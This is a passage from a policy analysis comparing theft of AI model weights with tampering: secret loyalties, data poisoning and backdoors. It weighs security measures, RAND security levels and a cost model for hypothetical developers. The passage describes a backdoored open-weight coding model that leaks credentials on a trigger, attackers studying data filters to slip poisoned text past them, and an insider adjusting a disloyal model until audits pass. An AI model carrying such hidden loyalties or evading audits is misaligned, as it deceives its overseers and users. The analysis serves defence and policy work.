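This measure treats a country as a single holder of power, so it ignores that a theft could make power more even between countries but much less even inside one of them. A dictator with a stolen model would not need a secret loyalty, because he could retrain the model to obey him and use it openly to replace officials who might resist. *PowerBench* notes that Anthropic's policies forbid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's forbid eroding people's participation in civic life. A thief could train away refusals based on such policies.

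Partial security affects who benefits from theft. Forethought expects stronger protection to deter weaker thieves more than it deters China, which has the skill and a powerful motive. If only the most capable states could steal a leading model, theft would leave the model with two or three holders rather than many.

Some tampering also evens out power. Lisa Thiergart argues in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the incentive for the United States and China to sabotage each other's models will rise steeply if the two countries are level when AI begins to automate research. A state that degraded its rival's best model would reduce the rival's power without gaining control of the model.

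### When secrecy itself concentrates power

Strictly protecting a model can also give its holders more power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he warns that restricting access in the name of safety lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He favours a well-funded research commons over unconditional openness.

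The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar argument about the limits on Anthropic's most capable models. It notes that the US government imposed export controls after a public dispute over the military's use of Claude, and that safety rules can also be used to discipline a company. It recommends spending more on repairing software and less on deciding who may use a model.

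One of its examples shows how a defence against copying can reduce openness. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the service switched to an older model if it detected a risky request. It notified users of the switch unless it suspected distillation. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible in those cases too. No attacker was involved, since Anthropic had authorised the change, but for two days some customers could not tell which model had answered them.

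Konwinski and the Stimson Center are mainly concerned with who can use a model, which is separate from who can copy it. Northmere could lock away its weights and still sell its assistant to everyone. Secrecy does more to concentrate power when it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the model. Auditors with access to weights and training data have found hidden behaviour that others missed when they only sent the model messages. If only 20 people at Northmere could reach the weights, a thief would have fewer accounts to target, but a disloyal executive would also have fewer colleagues to deceive.

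Outside auditors could inspect a company without it releasing the weights, by working on its premises on machines that limit what data can leave. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the US government how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents, and these reports would be of very little use to a thief. Spreading the models themselves more widely has a clearer downside. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about a single dominant project, accepts that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

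### When each attack is worse

Tampering does more to concentrate power if one company or national project is far ahead, its models help to run the government or train their own successors, and no outsider can inspect them. A loyal model would also help a principal who already holds power, such as a president or chief executive, more than an obscure engineer, because people already expect to follow a leader's instructions. This all assumes that models can have broad loyalties that survive repeated training, which nobody has yet shown.

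Theft does more to concentrate power if several companies remain closely matched and customers compare their models, because a loyalty planted in one model would then have less effect and be more likely to be discovered. The thief would also need enough chips to use the stolen model at scale, and either the means to dominate other countries or a government willing to use the model against its own people. This scenario is closer to the situation in late 2026, when people still approved the most important decisions at AI companies and no developer had a lasting lead.

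If one developer did gain such a lead, theft by a weaker state could reduce the concentration of power, while a secret loyalty would increase it. The theft might still be more dangerous in other ways, since that state could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons.

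## The case for defending against both together

Some security measures hinder both theft and tampering, so a developer can adopt them without deciding which is worse. An intruder who controls an engineer's account at Northmere may be able to copy a checkpoint, replace it or alter the data for the next model. Keeping the intruder out of the account prevents all three.

Banerjee, who supplies much of the case for ranking tampering higher, accepts a good deal of this argument. He thinks most defences against secret loyalties closely match existing advice on protecting weights or on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model that might be untrustworthy. His examples include tamper-proof logs, secure deployment systems and approval by several people for critical updates. In his view, companies already know how to build most of these security measures and mainly need to put them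 in place, although doing so would slow their staff down. He expects auditing models and filtering data to need far more research.

RAND's guidance also sometimes treats reading and changing alike. From SL2 upwards, it uses the term "sensitive interactions" for direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, and access to any settings that affect security. All of these require a hardware security key and leave a record that nobody can edit.

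But someone who can read the weights cannot always change them. Northmere's inference servers need only read access, so an intruder who controls one may be able to steal the model but not alter the master copy. Conversely, one of the interfaces RAND recommends at SL3 lets trusted researchers fine-tune a model without reading its weights. The argument for joint defence is therefore strongest for a company that has not yet separated the two kinds of access. It is weakest when the attacker is an outsider who plants poisoned text on public websites without entering the company's systems.

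### How one attack can help the other

A thief with Northmere's weights has a good starting point for a replacement model. A version made from those weights would write in much the same style and make many of the same mistakes, so customers would be less likely to notice a swap. It might also be cheap to make. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. That model is tiny by frontier standards, though, and a thief would still need a way to get the altered model onto Northmere's servers.

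The same experiment suggests how tampering could help a thief. When the researchers ran their altered model in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model work on software projects, it handed over the project's credentials when its trigger appeared. An AI company whose own coding agent did this could lose the keys that protect its weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that as models take over security engineering and AI research, poisoned data could lead to sabotaged research or to the theft of the models themselves.

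An attacker can also steal information about a company's defences and use it to tamper with the company's models. In the coding-agent scenario, the spies studied the company's data filters before writing text that would get past them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to protect integrity by keeping the design of their filters confidential. Banerjee also worries that an insider with private access to the tools that audit and monitor models could keep adjusting a disloyal model until it passed.

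### What each measure does

The table covers nine common measures. The last column shows where each appears in RAND's benchmarks, which list the protections RAND considers the minimum for each security level.

| Measure | Against theft | Against edits and swaps | Against corrupted training | In RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Fewer accounts can read the weights | Fewer accounts can change them | Protects private data but not public text | From SL1 |
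| Insider programme | Deters or catches some staff | Deters or catches some staff | Deters or catches some staff | From SL3 |
| Approval by several people | One person cannot copy the weights | One person cannot release a different model | One person cannot change datasets or training code | From SL3, for copying weights and changing sensitive code |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow or block the transfer | No effect | No effect | From SL3 for some access, SL4 for all |
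| Hardware-protected computing | Hides the weights from the rest of the server | Can block unapproved code | No effect if approved code trains on poisoned data | From SL4 |
| Signing of models and data | No effect | Reveals a changed file | Reveals changes made after signing | Only for code, at SL4 |
| Provenance records | Little effect | Show which version should be in use | Help trace bad data and affected models | Only for software, at SL4 |
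| Data auditing | No direct effect | No effect | Finds simple poison | Absent |
| Independent model audits | No direct effect, and may add risk | May find hidden behaviour | May find hidden behaviour | Absent |

The first three measures help in every column, though RAND designed its versions to prevent theft. At SL3, two people must approve any update to sensitive code, with no way for anyone to bypass the rule. Copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Northmere could apply the same rule to changes in its training data and to the release of each new model.

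An attacker with two stolen accounts could propose a change from one and approve it from the other. For SL4, RAND therefore recommends a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that guards the weights, so that others have time to see them and object. A delay like this would be just as useful for training code.

RAND's insider programme at SL3 includes screening staff with access to the weights every six months and training employees to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of convictions of employees for taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. The figure is about theft, but a colleague can report a grievance or an unexplained trip without knowing which attack the person is planning. At SL4, staff also receive instructions for going outside the company, for example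 to the FBI, to report suspected access that involves a senior official. This matters more for tampering, because executives have much more to gain from a loyal model than from a stolen copy.

Hardware-protected computing, also called confidential computing, runs a program in a sealed part of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read. In RAND's version, the sealed part runs only signed and audited code, which decrypts the weights, answers the request and releases nothing else. Signing the code therefore helps prevent theft, although signing the model does not stop a thief from using a copy. The same arrangement makes tampering harder, because an intruder who controls the rest of the server cannot run a different program on the weights. But the hardware is not ready to withstand the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on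 a sealed area in a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks.

For software, RAND's SL4 benchmark uses an integrity standard called SLSA, which grades how well a supplier can prove where a program came from and how it was built. RAND warns that SLSA does not rule out tampering with the source code or malicious code from the supplier. Similarly, a signature on a model does not rule out that the model was trained on poisoned data.

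RAND's most secure design would protect strongly against theft without preventing tampering. At SL5, a developer could store the weights in a tamper-proof device that can answer requests and fine-tune the model but can never output the weights. RAND would restrict fine-tuning so that nobody could use it to work out the weights. A disloyal researcher might still be able to make the device train the model on poisoned examples. RAND's rule that nobody may work with the system alone would help only if the second person understood what the examples would do.

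### Where the two goals conflict

Protection against theft can make tampering harder to investigate. RAND wants companies to keep the weights in a few central locations to limit theft. Banerjee and Aarne would like companies to save a copy of the weights from each step of training, and several copies of the training data in different places, so that tampering can be traced. But each saved checkpoint gives thieves another copy of the weights to steal. Northmere could keep only hashes for most steps, since nobody can turn a hash back into weights. It could then verify any checkpoint it still had, but it could not restore one it had deleted.

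Outside auditors create a harder conflict. At SL4, RAND would never allow third parties access to the weights or the protected systems that hold them, yet auditors with that access are the most likely to find hidden behaviour. Even a company's own auditors would have difficulty at SL3. RAND notes that popular software for studying a model's internal workings requires full access to the weights, which the software interfaces it recommends do not give.

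RAND does offer a way round this, which is to let staff examine the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Thiergart and colleagues would also allow research on a model's internal workings inside the most protected part of the network, but they would ban interactive programming there and require the developer to test and sign all code first. An auditor who spotted something odd might then have to wait days to run the next test. If Northmere wants both kinds of protection, it will have to admit a few vetted outsiders and approve their tools before they arrive.

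A report on secure third-party access to frontier models by RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, includes a matrix of access and risk. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online commentary, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day the company began its limited release. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case shows that a developer's security also depends on the outsiders to whom it gives access.

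Secrecy inside a company has drawbacks too. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing work on data filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They concede that this could make the filters worse and give more power to the few people who know how everything fits together. Restricting access to auditing tools could likewise make the tools worse, because the people who use them also find their faults.

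### Two security budgets

Whether a developer needs to rank the threats depends on the defenses it already has. Northmere, a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, has strong protection against theft. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, so Northmere needs 50 and has them. Ashgrove, a hypothetical start-up with 300 employees, would need 24 but has four, and it has little protection against either theft or tampering.

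Suppose that one successful theft or act of tampering would cost either Northmere or Ashgrove $1 billion. Each year, Northmere has a 2% chance of theft and a 4% chance of tampering, while Ashgrove has a 20% chance of theft and a 10% chance of tampering. Each company can hire five more people, enough for one of three projects.

| | Northmere | Ashgrove |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss from theft | $20 million | $200 million |
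| Expected yearly loss from tampering | $40 million | $100 million |
| Loss prevented by shared controls (access control, joint approval) | $6 million | $150 million |
| Loss prevented by limits on outgoing data | $5 million | $80 million |
| Loss prevented by signed releases and data records | $12 million | $30 million |

Ashgrove should start with the shared controls, which would halve both risks. Its managers could agree on this even if they disagreed completely about which risk is greater. A manager who thought tampering was harmless would choose the shared controls because they would prevent $100 million in theft losses, compared with $80 million for limits on outgoing data. One who thought theft was harmless would choose them because they would prevent $50 million in tampering losses, compared with $30 million for signing and records.

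Northmere already has most of the shared controls, so strengthening them would cut each risk by only a tenth. It therefore has to rank the threats to choose its best project. That project is signed releases and data records, unless a theft would do more than 2.4 times as much harm as tampering, in which case tighter limits on outgoing data would be worth more.

Ashgrove will face the same decision with its next five hires. Once the shared controls have halved its risks, limits on outgoing data would prevent $40 million of losses and signing would prevent $15 million. It should choose the limits unless tampering would do more than about 2.7 times as much harm as theft.

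These results assume that shared controls reduce both risks equally. If most of Ashgrove's tampering risk came from poisoned public text, access control would do little to reduce it, and a manager who cared only about tampering would rather spend the money on data auditing.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two companies real developers resemble. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, though this is a commentator's estimate and not the result of an inspection. If the estimate is right, the leading companies are in Northmere's position against criminals but closer to Ashgrove's against states.

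### Standards that cover both

Banerjee and Aarne want integrity to be part of the same security standards as confidentiality, so that companies do not have to follow competing frameworks. They would reuse RAND's attacker categories and define integrity protections for SL3, SL4 and SL5. They would start with SL3, because stopping states requires more research. The standards would cover data records, version control, access and insider monitoring while a model is in development. After release, a developer would have to prove to users which model and system prompt they were using. Banerjee and Aarne do not estimate the cost of these measures.

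One published scheme already addresses both theft and tampering, but only for the highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier AI companies, released its first draft standard in March 2026. It aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues name confidentiality, integrity and availability as the objectives. They list a model's inputs among the assets to protect because an attacker could use them to poison the model.

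Under the draft, all outside data stays in a physically separate area until automated screening clears it, and people review whatever the screening flags. This addresses poisoned public text, which RAND left out. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the required checks may miss poisoned text. They are unsure whether research will solve the problem in time.

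The draft also shows that ranking the threats can affect expensive decisions. It bases its rules for buildings on the US government's standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The rules that apply depend on whether a developer is mainly concerned about the theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage, stolen research and AI systems acting on their own. A company has to decide this before it builds a data centre, years before it knows which attack it will face. The draft would give Ashgrove little help with its first five hires, because this version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

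Standards are one of four steps that Banerjee and Aarne recommend to the US government:

- **Test attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private security firms tried to poison models. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
- **Voluntary standards.** NIST would write the joint standards, working with CAISI.
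- **Shared warnings.** The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies could exchange information about attacks. Companies would need explicit protection from competition law to share details of poisoning attempts.
- **Research.** Government research agencies such as DARPA would hire three programme managers, for detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that might be compromised.

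The test attacks would be the best evidence of how much the two defences overlap. The intelligence teams would try to reach training data, computing clusters and development systems, and could report how often a break-in gave them both read and write access. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, exposed serious weaknesses in American military networks. The exercise helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

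The poisoning tests would be less realistic because the private firms would work on replicas of a company's training systems. An attack on a real training run could ruin a model that had cost millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, since a developer's later training might remove the effect.
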